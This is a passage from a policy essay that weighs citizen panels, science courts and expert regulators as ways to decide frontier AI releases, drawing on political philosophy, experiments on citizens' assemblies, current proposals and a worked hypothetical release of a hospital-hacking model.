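Almost all of these procedures are slow by the standards of AI. Cambridge took six months to get from announcing its board to passing the ordinance, and the decision on Niakan's embryo research took more than four months. South Korea's panel deliberated for only 33 days, but setting it up took most of the preceding two months. The FDA generally aims to review an ordinary new drug within about ten months of accepting the application. By comparison, Executive Order 14409 allows the government up to 30 days with a frontier model, and Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users three days after the company released Fable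 5. Of the bodies described here, a permanent authority with trained members and fixed rules would have the best chance of keeping up, so Britain's embryology authority is a more practical precedent than Cambridge's board for decisions about individual models.

### The science court

In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed separating questions of fact from questions of value in public arguments about technology. He thought scientists could answer the factual questions but had no special authority on the others. A "science court" would decide only the disputed facts.

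A presidential task force published a procedure for such a court in August 1976, the month Sullivan announced the Cambridge board. Each side's case manager would list the factual claims that mattered to that side's argument, and the opposing manager would accept or challenge each one. Scientists from neighbouring fields, with no stake in the dispute, would act as judges. They would hear the two sides question each other about the challenged claims and then publish their conclusions. They would not recommend a policy, because that was a job for elected officials and the public. Kantrowitz was still arguing for separating facts from values at a much later meeting, according to the Human Genome Project Information Archive.

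A science court might determine how often a frontier model can break into a well-defended network. A citizen panel could then consider whether the benefits of releasing the model justify that danger. The panel would not have to choose between experts whose arguments it could not understand, and the developer could not present its own tolerance for risk as a technical finding.

The main objection is that scientists cannot settle many factual questions without making value judgments. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide how much evidence is enough, and that the amount depends on how bad a mistake would be.

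Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 independent attempts at a dangerous task, and it fails every time. If its true success rate were 3%, it would fail all 100 attempts about 5% of the time:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An evaluator willing to accept a 5% risk of error can therefore report that the success rate is below about 3%, while one who accepts only a 1% risk must put the limit at about 4.5%, since 0.955¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01. Both limits follow correctly from the same results, so which one to report depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous ability than to exaggerate one.

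Values also affect which facts people look for. The NIH's guidelines concentrated on keeping organisms inside the laboratory, while Vellucci and his constituents kept asking about the sewers. When the Cambridge citizens' board met again in 1980 to question Biogen, it learned that many buildings near the site were served by wooden pipes more than a century old, which often leaked into basements. Nobody yet knew whether the laboratory would drain into these pipes. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before releasing it. A science court that considered only the claims on the experts' lists might never have discussed the pipes.

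The two sides may not agree on what a science court should consider. Minnesota's governor proposed one in the late 1970s for a dispute about a high-voltage power line. The farmers who opposed the project did not want to limit the argument to the line's health effects, and the court never sat.

A less ambitious version of Kantrowitz's idea avoids some of these problems. Evaluators could report both limits, 3% and 4.5%, explain the risk of error behind each, and let the panel choose. A long series of tests would involve hundreds of decisions, so evaluators could do this only for the few that would change the recommendation. They could also let the panel add its own questions before testing began.

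## Does lay participation make a decision more legitimate?

Calling a decision legitimate can mean that the people who made it had the right to make it, or only that the public believes they did. The belief matters because people who think a process was fair are more willing to accept a result they dislike, but it doesn't determine who has the right to decide. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, points out that surveys can measure what citizens consider legitimate, but whether they are correct can be shown only by argument.

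### The people who bear the risk

The simplest argument for giving laypeople power is that people who may suffer from a decision should have a say in it. If a company releases a model that makes cyberattacks easier, an attack on a hospital may harm patients who have never used the model, while the company's managers and shareholders collect the profit.

The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say is hard to turn into a rule about who decides. A frontier model could affect almost anyone, and a panel of 100 that mirrored the world's population would have only about four American members. The affected group also depends on the decision, because releasing the model exposes everyone to the risk, while blocking it mainly affects would-be users. Lafont would keep a narrower principle, that people should have a say over the rules they must obey. That suits a licensing law,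 but it leaves out a hospital patient abroad who could be affected by the model but isn't subject to American law.

A panel chosen by lottery gives most people little say in its decisions. With 100 seats, each American adult's chance of serving would be about one in 2.7 million. Lahav nevertheless argues in *The Jury and Participatory Democracy* that the best case for juries is that citizens make the decisions, whether or not they make better ones.

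Lahav's example is *Scott v. Harris*, in which a police officer ended a high-speed chase by bumping the fleeing car off the road, leaving the driver paralysed. The legal question was whether the officer had acted reasonably. After watching a video of the chase, eight of the nine US Supreme Court justices thought that no reasonable jury could side with the driver, so no jury heard the case. Members of the public disagreed with one another when researchers later showed them the video. Lahav thinks a jury should have decided, because the ruling set the risks that police may impose on everyone else. But this argument doesn't by itself favour a jury or a citizen panel over elected officials, who also speak for the people who bear a risk.

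### Why knowledge does not confer authority

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. He imagines replying to an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what a patient should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to control the patient's diet.

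Estlund holds that authority over others needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Even if political experts exist, reasonable people disagree about who they are. Giving more power to the educated would not solve this, because educated people might share biases that outweigh their knowledge, including some that nobody has noticed yet. The same problem arises with AI, where experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the risk of catastrophe, and a reasonable person could refuse to let either group decide for everyone.

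But Estlund doesn't think a fair procedure is enough to give a decision authority. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict carries authority even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer. A court that decided cases by tossing a coin would treat both sides equally, but nobody would have much reason to respect its verdicts. On this view, a citizen panel that did no better than chance would have no authority either.

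The argument is strongest against experts who claim power only because of what they know. It is weaker against the Food and Drug Administration, whose scientists have power because Congress gave it to them. It is also hard to apply to companies. A developer that releases a model gives nobody orders, so it may not be claiming authority in Estlund's sense, though it does expose people to a risk they didn't choose.

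### A right to competent decisions

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that when the stakes are high, people have a right to decision-makers who are competent and act in good faith. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he imagines jurors who convict a man of murder after ignoring the evidence, or because they believe a bizarre conspiracy theory or dislike people of his kind. Most of us would say that the state has no right to punish him on that verdict, even if it chose the jurors fairly. Brennan thinks that ordinary voters often don't meet this standard either, and he is open to "epistocracy", in which knowledgeable people have more political power.

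Suppose a citizen panel chosen by lottery misreads a safety test and approves a model that criminals then use to shut down a hospital. Telling the patients that the lottery was fair would be a poor answer. This seems to me the most serious objection to giving laypeople the final word on technical questions.

Brennan's principle also rules out many experts. A manager whose bonus depends on the release may not be acting in good faith, and an AI evaluator who is competent to measure a model's abilities may have no special competence in weighing one harm against another. Laypeople can also become more competent. Brennan considers the philosopher Claudio López-Guerra's "enfranchisement lottery", in which randomly chosen citizens study the issues before they vote, much as a citizen panel does. He also considers a council of knowledgeable people that could veto laws but not make them. South Korea's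 nuclear regulator had a similar power over the reactors that the citizen panel wanted to finish. Estlund could still ask why everyone should accept the council's veto, but a power to stop something dangerous is easier to justify than a power to decide everything.

### Blind deference

Lafont objects to citizen panels on democratic grounds. When a panel has the final word, millions of people must accept the judgment of a few hundred whom they did not choose. Lafont calls this "blind deference", meaning that people defer without any reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made themselves after thinking it through with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly to that candidate.

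Deferring to an expert isn't blind just because you lack the expert's knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about computer security can reasonably rely on an AI evaluator to say whether a model can hack a bank, since she would presumably agree if she had the same training. But she has much less reason to expect the evaluator to share her view of whether the benefits justify the danger.

Lafont doesn't think it helps that the panel is likely to be right, because "you may blindly obey decisions but you cannot blindly make them your own". If a majority of the panel approves editing the genes of human embryos, its members may think the procedure is harmless, or that it is risky but worth it. A citizen who hears only the verdict can't tell what else she would have to accept if she agreed.

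Lafont also claims, too strongly, that when a panel is divided, outsiders have no more reason to think the majority shares their values than to think the minority does. If a panel mirrors the public and splits 65 to 35, about 65% of the public would probably have joined the majority after the same briefing. Someone with no idea how her values compare with other people's therefore has about a 65% chance of agreeing with the result. Lafont accepts similar reasoning about ordinary majority voting, where she grants that a person who defers because majority rule will most often give her what she wants is not deferring blindly. But the 65% estimate doesn't apply to people who know they are unusual, such as a security researcher who needs a model that most of the public fears.

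Hélène Landemore, who would give most lawmaking to randomly chosen citizens, has replied to other critics in a symposium introduced by Mansbridge. She argues that a random sample is more likely than an elected parliament to reflect the public's preferences and knowledge. She also thinks the whole system needs referendums to be legitimate, and that citizens should be able to start them. *On blind deference in Open Democracy* takes up Lafont's charge of blind deference and argues that neither the lottery nor open participation by volunteers gives everyone else enough control to avoid it. That leaves referendums as the main way to give them that control. Nobody could hold one for every new frontier model, but voters or their representatives could approve the rules that a panel applies.

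Lafont prefers panels that inform public debate to panels that decide. Even with the first kind, she worries about people who copy a panel's recommendation without considering its reasons. If they raised support for a proposal from 65% to 80% in a referendum, opponents would face a consensus that didn't really exist. Her objection doesn't favour experts either, since she also criticises "expertocratic shortcuts" in *A militant defence of democracy*.

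### Why people accept decisions they lose

Psychologists have studied since the 1970s why people accept rulings that go against them. According to their main theory, procedural justice, people care about how authorities reach a decision as well as what they get. Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and found that their views of the police and courts depended more on whether they thought the procedures were fair than on whether they had won. This finding was a correlation, and people who already trust the police may remember an encounter as fairer than it was.

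In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had students do a task with a target that the experimenter set. Students who could give their opinion before the target was set rated the procedure as fairest. Those who could speak only after the final target was announced still rated it fairer than those who could not speak. People seem to value a hearing even when it can't change anything, so an organisation could make a process feel fairer without giving up any power.

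There is less evidence on whether people trust juries more than judges. In a 2004 poll for the American Bar Association, three-quarters of Americans said they would rather have a jury than a judge decide their own case, but this doesn't show that losers accept a jury's verdict more readily. *The Civil Jury as a Political Institution* (Solomon and Hannaford-Agor, 2014) summarises some possible reasons for this preference. The historian William Nelson argues that random selection protects jurors from the suspicion that they favour powerful interests. Christina Carbone and Victoria Plaut argue that a jury's diversity inspires confidence, but only in communities that think diversity matters to fairness.

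Jury service also affects the jurors. John Gastil and colleagues compared court and voting records and found that people who had served on criminal juries became somewhat more likely to vote. They found no such effect for civil juries. Citizen panels might have a similar benefit, but it would reach very few people. Lahav considers even the jury's educational role more symbolic than real, because so few citizens serve.

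### Experiments with citizen panels

The best evidence on how outsiders react comes from experiments in which people read about a fictional decision and rate it. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether the state should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week. They then told all participants that the decision had gone against their wishes, because people who win tend to accept almost any process. Participants read that either parliament or a referendum had made the decision. Some also read that a citizen panel had first made a recommendation, which the decision either followed or rejected.

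The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's ratings normally vary. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Change in the process | Perceived fairness | Acceptance of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a panel whose advice prevails | +0.37 | +0.22 |
| Adding a panel whose advice is rejected | +0.17 | No clear effect |
| Holding a referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +0.57 | +0.45 |

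A panel whose recommendation was followed raised acceptance by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10, a modest gain. A referendum raised it by about twice as much. The effects came mainly from people with little trust in politicians, so a panel might help most where people trust officials least.

Part of the gain may have come from participants doubting their own opinion, not from a sense of fairness. The decision went against every participant, so a panel whose advice was followed had also disagreed with them, while a panel whose advice was rejected had agreed with them. Participants in the first group therefore learned that ordinary people had studied the question and disagreed with them, which may have made some less sure of their view.

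Christensen, Himmelroos and Setälä (2020) tested how 1,243 people in Finland reacted to a parliamentary decision on euthanasia. Whether people liked the result mattered most, but involving either experts or citizens also made the process seem more legitimate. This is some reason to involve both groups, but no reason to choose citizens over experts.

Seeing other people's reasons may matter more than taking part. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 181 Americans vote on workplace policies, such as a $30 minimum wage, and told all of them that they had lost. Some could first explore a display of other participants' views and hear recordings of the experiences behind them. The display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations. It raised willingness to comply by 0.34, though a difference that large could arise by chance about 6% of the time.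 A long interview about their own lives and opinions made people feel more heard but had no clear effect on their trust. Several people who never saw the display called the process a "black box".

People who take part in a panel may accept defeat more easily. The National Civic League's *Why Even the "Losers" Embraced the Outcome* describes a study of a June 2023 citizens' assembly whose losing members largely accepted the result. However, they had spent time with the winners, which the rest of the public would not have done.

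All these experiments measured what people said about decisions that didn't affect them. Someone who loses a job to a newly released model, or a company that isn't allowed to sell one, may be much less willing to accept the decision.

### What weakens the effect

People care more about who sits on a panel than about whether its members are chosen by lottery. Jacobs and Kaufmann found in *The right kind of participation?* that people saw a process with a randomly selected panel as more legitimate than one without public participation, but no more legitimate than one open to volunteers.

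Bias in a panel's membership does more harm when people know about it. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on this, including one in which 1,308 people in Ireland read about an unwelcome decision on basic income. A panel that closely mirrored the population raised both perceived fairness and acceptance by about 0.6 standard deviations. The gain fell by roughly half if the panel had 5 percentage points too many people from the opposing side, and disappeared if it had 20 points too many. Even if the public is evenly divided and the lottery is perfect, a panel of 100 will over-represent a given side by at least 5 points almost one time in five.

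Few people learn a panel's exact make-up. But if a panel blocked a developer's model, the developer would have good reason to publicise any imbalance among the panel's members.

Matching a panel to the population by age, sex and region doesn't prevent this. Kalayci and colleagues asked 1,151 people in Britain which of two possible members would represent them better, and shared politics mattered much more than shared demographics. In their simulations, panels with demographic quotas matched the range of opinion on climate change no better than simple random samples. Adding quotas for party support barely helped. A panel on AI would probably need to balance its members' initial opinions of AI directly, as South Korea did with opinions of nuclear power. *Fair Enough?*, a study in Luxembourg by Paulis, Pilet and colleagues, found that sceptics of climate policy were more willing to accept a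 climate assembly's proposals when the assembly represented people like them fairly.

Ignoring the panel's advice removes most of the benefit, and in a 2023 experiment by Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere it made the process less legitimate than if no panel had met. Governments reject such advice often enough for this to matter. Germann and colleagues report that the French government rejected 53% of the proposals from its citizens' convention on climate and weakened or changed another 37%, leaving only about a tenth intact. Landemore counts at least a quarter as having become law, presumably including some of the modified ones. She also cites a review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations in 81% of cases. But the OECD had data for only 55 of the roughly 600 panels it knew about, and governments may be more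 willing to report on advice they took.

None of these experiments tested a panel paid for by a company with a stake in the answer. The nearest evidence is from 2017, when John Besley and colleagues found that Americans thought less of a health research team if it included an industry partner. Adding partners from universities or government did little to improve their opinion. People would probably have the same suspicion of a panel that an AI company organised to judge its own model, however fairly the company chose the members.

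### Expert bodies that decide in secret

The officials who review frontier models under the secret American framework answer to an elected president, which gives them one claim to authority that a company's safety team lacks. This partly meets Estlund's objection. But voters can't hold a president responsible for criteria they have never seen, and a developer or member of the public can't tell whether officials who decided against them applied those criteria consistently.

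Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking Brennan's requirements, so they have to take the reviewers' competence and honesty on trust. By Lafont's definition, citizens who accept the reviewers' decisions defer blindly unless they have some other reason to expect the reviewers to share their priorities. The same objections would apply to a citizen panel that met in secret and gave no reasons.

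Some secrecy is justified, since publishing the details of a test could help criminals or let companies train a model to pass it. The government could keep those details classified and still publish who decides, which dangers they consider, how much risk they tolerate and a short explanation of each decision. But a short official explanation may not win over people who opposed the decision. Everyone in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues saw a brief justification of the result, and trust was higher among those who could also explore other participants' views and experiences.

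The researchers fixed every result in their experiment in advance and chose which participants' views to display so that the majority would appear to support each result. The display still raised trust. A government or company could mislead the public in the same way, so published reasons need an independent check by someone who can see the evidence behind them.

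## What lay roles have been proposed for frontier AI, and would they work?

Most writers who want laypeople to help govern frontier AI would have them set general principles or limits. None of the proposals described here clearly lets a citizen panel decide whether a company may release a particular model, the way a jury decides whether a defendant is guilty.

### Proposals for citizen panels

Staff at AI companies write statements of values and rules and train their models to follow them. Anthropic calls its statement a constitution. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans should select three constitutions, and that a company should have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts.

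Council members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing, with training materials from experts in government and industry. They would choose among constitutions from AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test how models behave under each constitution, and could recall the council if new model abilities made a constitution inadequate. A company could ignore the council by giving up federal contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so.

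Frazier's council would have more practical power than most citizen panels, but it would have no say in whether a model is safe enough to release. A model can follow a good constitution in almost every conversation and still be too dangerous to release, because criminals may find a way around its safeguards.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who favours choosing decision-makers by lottery, proposes consulting much of the world in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026). First, the chatbots that already have about a billion monthly users each would ask people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months, and people would then discuss the draft with one another online. Local and national citizens' assemblies would follow, and a global assembly could ratify, change or replace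 the text.

The finished constitution would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite even though no court can enforce it. She accepts that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that AI models might distort what people tell them. She cites an Economist investigation that found 25 frontier models often expressed more extreme values than average respondents in a survey of 88 countries. The assemblies could correct such distortions, but they would take years, and by then companies and governments might have grown used to the draft.

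A month later, she took up a narrower question with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that AI companies and governments would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies, which would help. But a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang conclude that a slowdown also needs a witness every side finds credible, and they propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments. Setting a pace for the whole industry would affect every release, but it would not settle whether any particular model is safe.

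Xiyue's blog post *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) divides the work among assemblies, specialists and officials. Assemblies would decide beforehand what society values and how much risk it will bear, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because that takes speed and training and because some of the details could be dangerous to share. Officials would respond to emergencies within limits an assembly had set in advance. Xiyue does not propose a penalty for officials who exceed those limits, so a court or legislature would have to enforce them.

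The essay *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* goes further in one respect by proposing parallel citizen juries to oversee artificial general intelligence. Their oversight could conceivably cover individual releases.

### Proposals for expert oversight

Proposals for expert oversight are older than those for lay roles, and most would carry more legal force. In May 2023, Sam Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus both asked Congress for an AI agency like the Food and Drug Administration, as Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) recount in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Marcus also wanted scientists to test new models before public release. Landemore and colleagues responded by arguing for citizens chosen by lottery.

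California has the most advanced expert-led plan. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September 2026 and released the resulting report on 18 November. It recommends that the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards, and that independent testers check models during training, development and deployment. Under the plan, the state could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. None of the main recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) involves a citizen panel.

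*Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) attributes the recommendations to a panel of experts. A state agency wrote the report after consulting four people. Three are professors who work on how to govern technology, and the fourth is a former manager at Google and Twitter who later worked in the White House. Their expertise is mostly in governance, and other people would have to test the models.

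The recommendations need new laws. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

California will also have to find independent testers. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes AI evaluators as professionals who audit systems on behalf of the companies that make them. Newsom has signed one law that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and another that creates a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. If the November recommendations also become law, California's officials and evaluators will have powers that most of the proposed citizen panels lack.

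### What public deliberations on AI have produced

Most public exercises on AI have asked people about the technology in general, but a citizens' jury in Brussels considered a specific, hypothetical system. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes how about 20 residents met for three eight-hour sessions to discuss an AI system that would ration electricity during a shortage. They heard expert witnesses, took home an information folder and wrote short stories about a future in which the system existed. They produced a ranked list of the households that should get power first, a list of values, and conditions for using the system.

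The jurors could not ask whether the city should use such a system at all, because the organisers used guidance ethics, a method that helps people shape a technology on the assumption that it will arrive. A panel using this method to consider a frontier model could attach conditions to its release but could not refuse it. Many jurors also dropped out, even though the organisers paid them and held the sessions at weekends. Pop Stefanija and Heyman think the process valued people's experience, but warn that such a jury's recommendations may change nothing.

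Engaged California, a state programme, is much larger but less representative, because it is open to any resident who wants to take part. It asked Californians how AI might affect their work, in a questionnaire that ran from 7 May to 2 July 2026, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). Small-group discussions followed. Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement* reports that the state uses AI to turn residents' comments into policy recommendations. The state also planned live discussions with a smaller, representative group later in the year, according to Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate* (2026).

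When Newsom announced the results on 13 October, the three themes with the most support were holding AI companies responsible for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how people can use AI safely. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), which relies on the governor's own announcement, reports him saying that the recommendations would help guide policy. Five weeks later, the main recommendations of the expert-led report covered safety but not AI's use of resources. The experts had a narrower task, so this doesn't show that they ignored the public, but it is hard to identify anything in their recommendations that came from the consultation.

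A Taiwanese deliberation on scam advertisements seems to have had more effect. According to Tang (2026), participants talked online at 44 tables of ten, and each table could put forward only ideas that everyone at it could live with. Tang reports that 85% of participants endorsed the main package of recommendations, and that advertisements in which scammers impersonated someone fell by 94% within a year. The fall is impressive if the recommendations caused it, but experts might have suggested the same measures. Nearly everyone also dislikes scams, whereas a frontier model that helps both hospitals and criminals would divide people more.

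Belgium chose 60 people by lottery for a panel on AI in 2024. They met over three weekends to help shape a European vision for the technology, and Democracy Technologies notes that the aim was not to debate a particular law. When the task is that broad, a government can easily praise the result without acting on it.

AI companies have run their own public consultation exercises. Landemore reports that Meta had nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discuss harassment in virtual reality in 2022, and that more than 1,000 took part in each of two later forums on generative AI. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to develop ways of gathering public views on AI. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

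Anthropic made the most direct use of public input. In 2023 it worked with a non-profit organisation to collect principles from about 1,000 Americans, then trained a model on them. In some areas, this model gave less biased answers than one trained on the company's own principles. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with advice from a few outside experts. A company that pays for a consultation can decide afterwards how much of it to use, and none of these companies let the public decide on a release.

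### An invented release request

Suppose a company asks to release Lantern, a hypothetical model that is unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software. It could help hospitals repair their systems or help criminals break into them.

The first job is to measure what Lantern can do. Evaluators have it attack 50 copies of a hospital network, and it breaks into 20 of them. The best model already on sale breaks into 5. Evaluators need that comparison to tell how much Lantern adds to what criminals can do now.

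Laypeople have little to contribute to this measurement. Jurors and judges both tended to miss flaws planted in scientific studies, so a second team of evaluators, whom the company neither chose nor paid, should check the test for mistakes. But citizens might suggest what to test. A nurse could point out that many hospitals run old equipment that the copies left out, much as residents of Cambridge pointed out leaking sewers.

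Someone then has to estimate the serious harm from releasing Lantern, which here means cyberattacks in the first year that each kill at least 50 people and would not have happened without Lantern. Two forecasters break the problem into steps.

| Step | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals get round Lantern's safeguards | 30% | 10% |
| If so, they attack hospitals before the hospitals fix the flaws | 20% | 20% |
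| If so, at least 50 people die | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of serious harm (the product) | 1.5% | 0.5% |

AI evaluators know most about the safeguards, but the other two steps depend on what criminals and hospitals do. Nobody has shown that AI experts forecast this better than other people, so the forecasters should include specialists in crime and hospital management. Each forecaster should write down an estimate before hearing the others', because hearing an early number can pull later estimates toward it. A citizen panel could question the forecasters, but the 2022 tournament gives little reason to expect the panel's own estimates to be more accurate.

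### Who should set the acceptable risk?

The decision threshold depends on how bad it would be to release Lantern wrongly compared with blocking it wrongly. If a wrongful release is 100 times as bad, the formula from the jury research gives

1 / (1 + 100) ≈ 0.99%

so an official should block the release if the chance of serious harm is above about 1%. Forecaster A's estimate is above that and forecaster B's is below it.

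The ratio of 100 can matter more than the forecasters' disagreement. If a wrongful release is 10 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is about 9%, and releasing is better under either forecast. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1%, and blocking is better under either. The choice of forecaster changes the decision only if the ratio is between about 66 and 199.

Experts can estimate the factual part of the ratio, such as how many attacks hospitals would prevent with Lantern and how soon a safer model might do the same work. The rest depends on values, such as how to weigh 50 deaths against a year's delay in repairing thousands of hospitals, and whether the company's lost profit should count. Lantern's developer is a poor choice to set the ratio, because it would lose the profit from a blocked release but bear only part of the harm from a bad one. Officials who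 answer to voters have a better claim to set it, provided they publish it.

The American public may want more caution than the Trump administration, which has rejected a slowdown. In five national polls in 2026, 55% to 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). But these answers don't reveal a ratio, because someone who wants AI to slow down might still want hospitals to have Lantern tomorrow.

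An organiser could help panel members set the ratio by asking whether they would keep 10 safe models like Lantern off the market for a year to stop one that would cause a serious attack, then repeating the question with 100 and 1,000. Someone who says yes to 100 and no to 1,000 puts the ratio between those numbers. Members should not have to come up with a ratio unaided, because people who agreed about a company's misconduct named very different sums when they had no reference point.

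Even then, the numbers members are offered could influence their answers. To measure this effect, some members should start with 1,000 and work down. Others should consider an attack that kills 5,000 people instead of 50. If they give the same ratio as members who considered 50 deaths, members are probably ignoring the size of the harm, as the citizens in the railroad experiment did.

Most people would have had no say in the panel's ratio, so a legislature could vote on it after hearing from the panel, and publish its reasons if it chose a different one.

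### Applying the threshold and choosing conditions

The average of the two forecasts for Lantern is 1%, just above the threshold of 0.99%. Nobody can forecast a cyberattack that precisely, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the company must show that the risk is below the threshold, it cannot release Lantern to everyone, but it probably can if the government must show that the risk is above the threshold.

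The legislature should also settle that question in advance, and a permanent body could then apply the rule to each model. Judges resisted political bias when they applied familiar legal rules, and a permanent body with published criteria could develop similar habits. A new citizen panel for each model would bring a fresh perspective, but two panels might treat similar models differently because they had different members. This part of the decision most resembles a jury's verdict, but choosing members by lottery may help least here because the panel would be applying a value judgment the public had already made.

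Conditions could make a release acceptable. Suppose that for three months the company gives Lantern only to the security staff of 200 hospitals. Forecaster A now puts the chance that criminals get to use it at 4% instead of 30%, so the chance of serious harm is

0.04 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.2%

which is well below the threshold. The hospitals can also fix many flaws before anyone else gets access.

A panel could choose among limited releases that evaluators had designed, much as the Cambridge board borrowed its rule about weakened bacteria. The options would also have to include outright refusal, which the Brussels jury did not have. The panel could also set the criteria for choosing the 200 hospitals, such as reserving places for small rural ones. Officials should apply those criteria, because hospitals would lobby a panel that picked them by name.

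### Reviewing the decision afterwards

Suppose the company later releases Lantern to everyone and an attack kills 60 people. Xiyue would have an assembly review whether the officials acted legitimately. Laypeople seem well placed to do this, since they didn't make the decision and have no careers to protect. But knowing about the attack could make the officials' decision look worse to them than it was, and professional reviewers would be prone to the same hindsight bias.

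Reviewers could avoid much of the bias by first reading only what the officials knew at the time. They could also review a random sample of releases without knowing which ones turned out badly. Their criticism of the officials would be more convincing if they found the same carelessness in cases where nothing went wrong. Hiding the outcome would be difficult for an attack everyone had read about, but it could work for smaller incidents.

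A review should also cover the total risk. If officials approve 50 models, each with an independent 0.9% chance of serious harm, the chance of at least one such attack is

1 − 0.991⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

The formula treats this as acceptable because the 50 models also bring benefits. But people who accepted a risk of just under 1% might not have realised they were also accepting a risk of more than one in three. The panel that advises on the ratio should see both figures.

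### Speed

Frazier's council would spend three months on its briefing, but the government's voluntary review of a frontier model lasts up to 30 days. A panel that began work when a company submitted its model would usually finish too late.

*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* answers that citizen panels can reconvene quickly. That is plausible for members who already know the subject, but not for a new group. DemNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, suggests that deliberation may be a way to slow things down on purpose, just enough to take account of legitimacy and safety. This is a fair reply when a company wants to release a new model, since delay also gives evaluators more time, but a poor one when criminals are already using a model to attack hospitals and an official has to decide that night whether to order a shutdown.

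In the Lantern example, a panel advises on the ratio before any company applies, so it delays nobody. Xiyue's limits on emergency powers would work the same way. But a new model may pose a danger that nobody considered in advance. A legislature could let officials block such a model for a fixed period, after which the order would lapse unless a panel agreed to extend it. The period would have to be short for the panel's review to matter. Lutnick's order against Anthropic lasted eighteen days, so a panel that met after a month would have had nothing to review.

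### Secrecy

Officials may refuse to show citizens a test that reveals how to break into hospitals. Xiyue raises this as a reason to keep assemblies away from technical incidents. Jurors have heard classified evidence in terrorism trials, but any criminal who obtained a tested method of attack could use it.

A panel can judge how bad an attack would be without knowing how to carry it out. It can set the ratio in public, using invented cases like Lantern, without learning what any real model can do. Secrecy causes more trouble later, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials used the ratio. A few panel members, drawn by lot and bound by the same restrictions as jurors who hear classified evidence, could read the full file with an independent evaluator and report whether officials had followed the rules. They would depend on the evaluator for technical points but could see for themselves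 whether officials had blocked one company's model at 0.5% and approved another's at 1.5%.

### Lobbying

Citizens chosen by lottery can't seek re-election, so they don't need campaign money. Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemNext, argues on the podcast Denizen that this removes much of lobbyists' opportunity to influence them. But companies can still try to influence what members read. Under Frazier's plan, industry experts would help write the council's training materials, and AI companies would submit some of the constitutions. Landemore's consultation would run on the chatbots of the companies it was meant to guide. She proposes that the United Nations convene the final assembly so that the companies don't own the process, but the companies' models would already have written the draft.

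A clear rule against interference would help. A California bill, *AB 2103*, would prohibit outside funders of Engaged California from helping to choose topics or taking part in the deliberation.

Open consultations are also more vulnerable than panels to fake participants. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that AI can fake public opinion, and that the case for AI-assisted deliberation fails if people can't trust that the contributions are human. Someone with a good language model could send a state website ten thousand different comments in favour of Lantern. Faking participants would be much harder at a meeting of 100 panel members whose identities the organisers had checked.

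### Effects abroad

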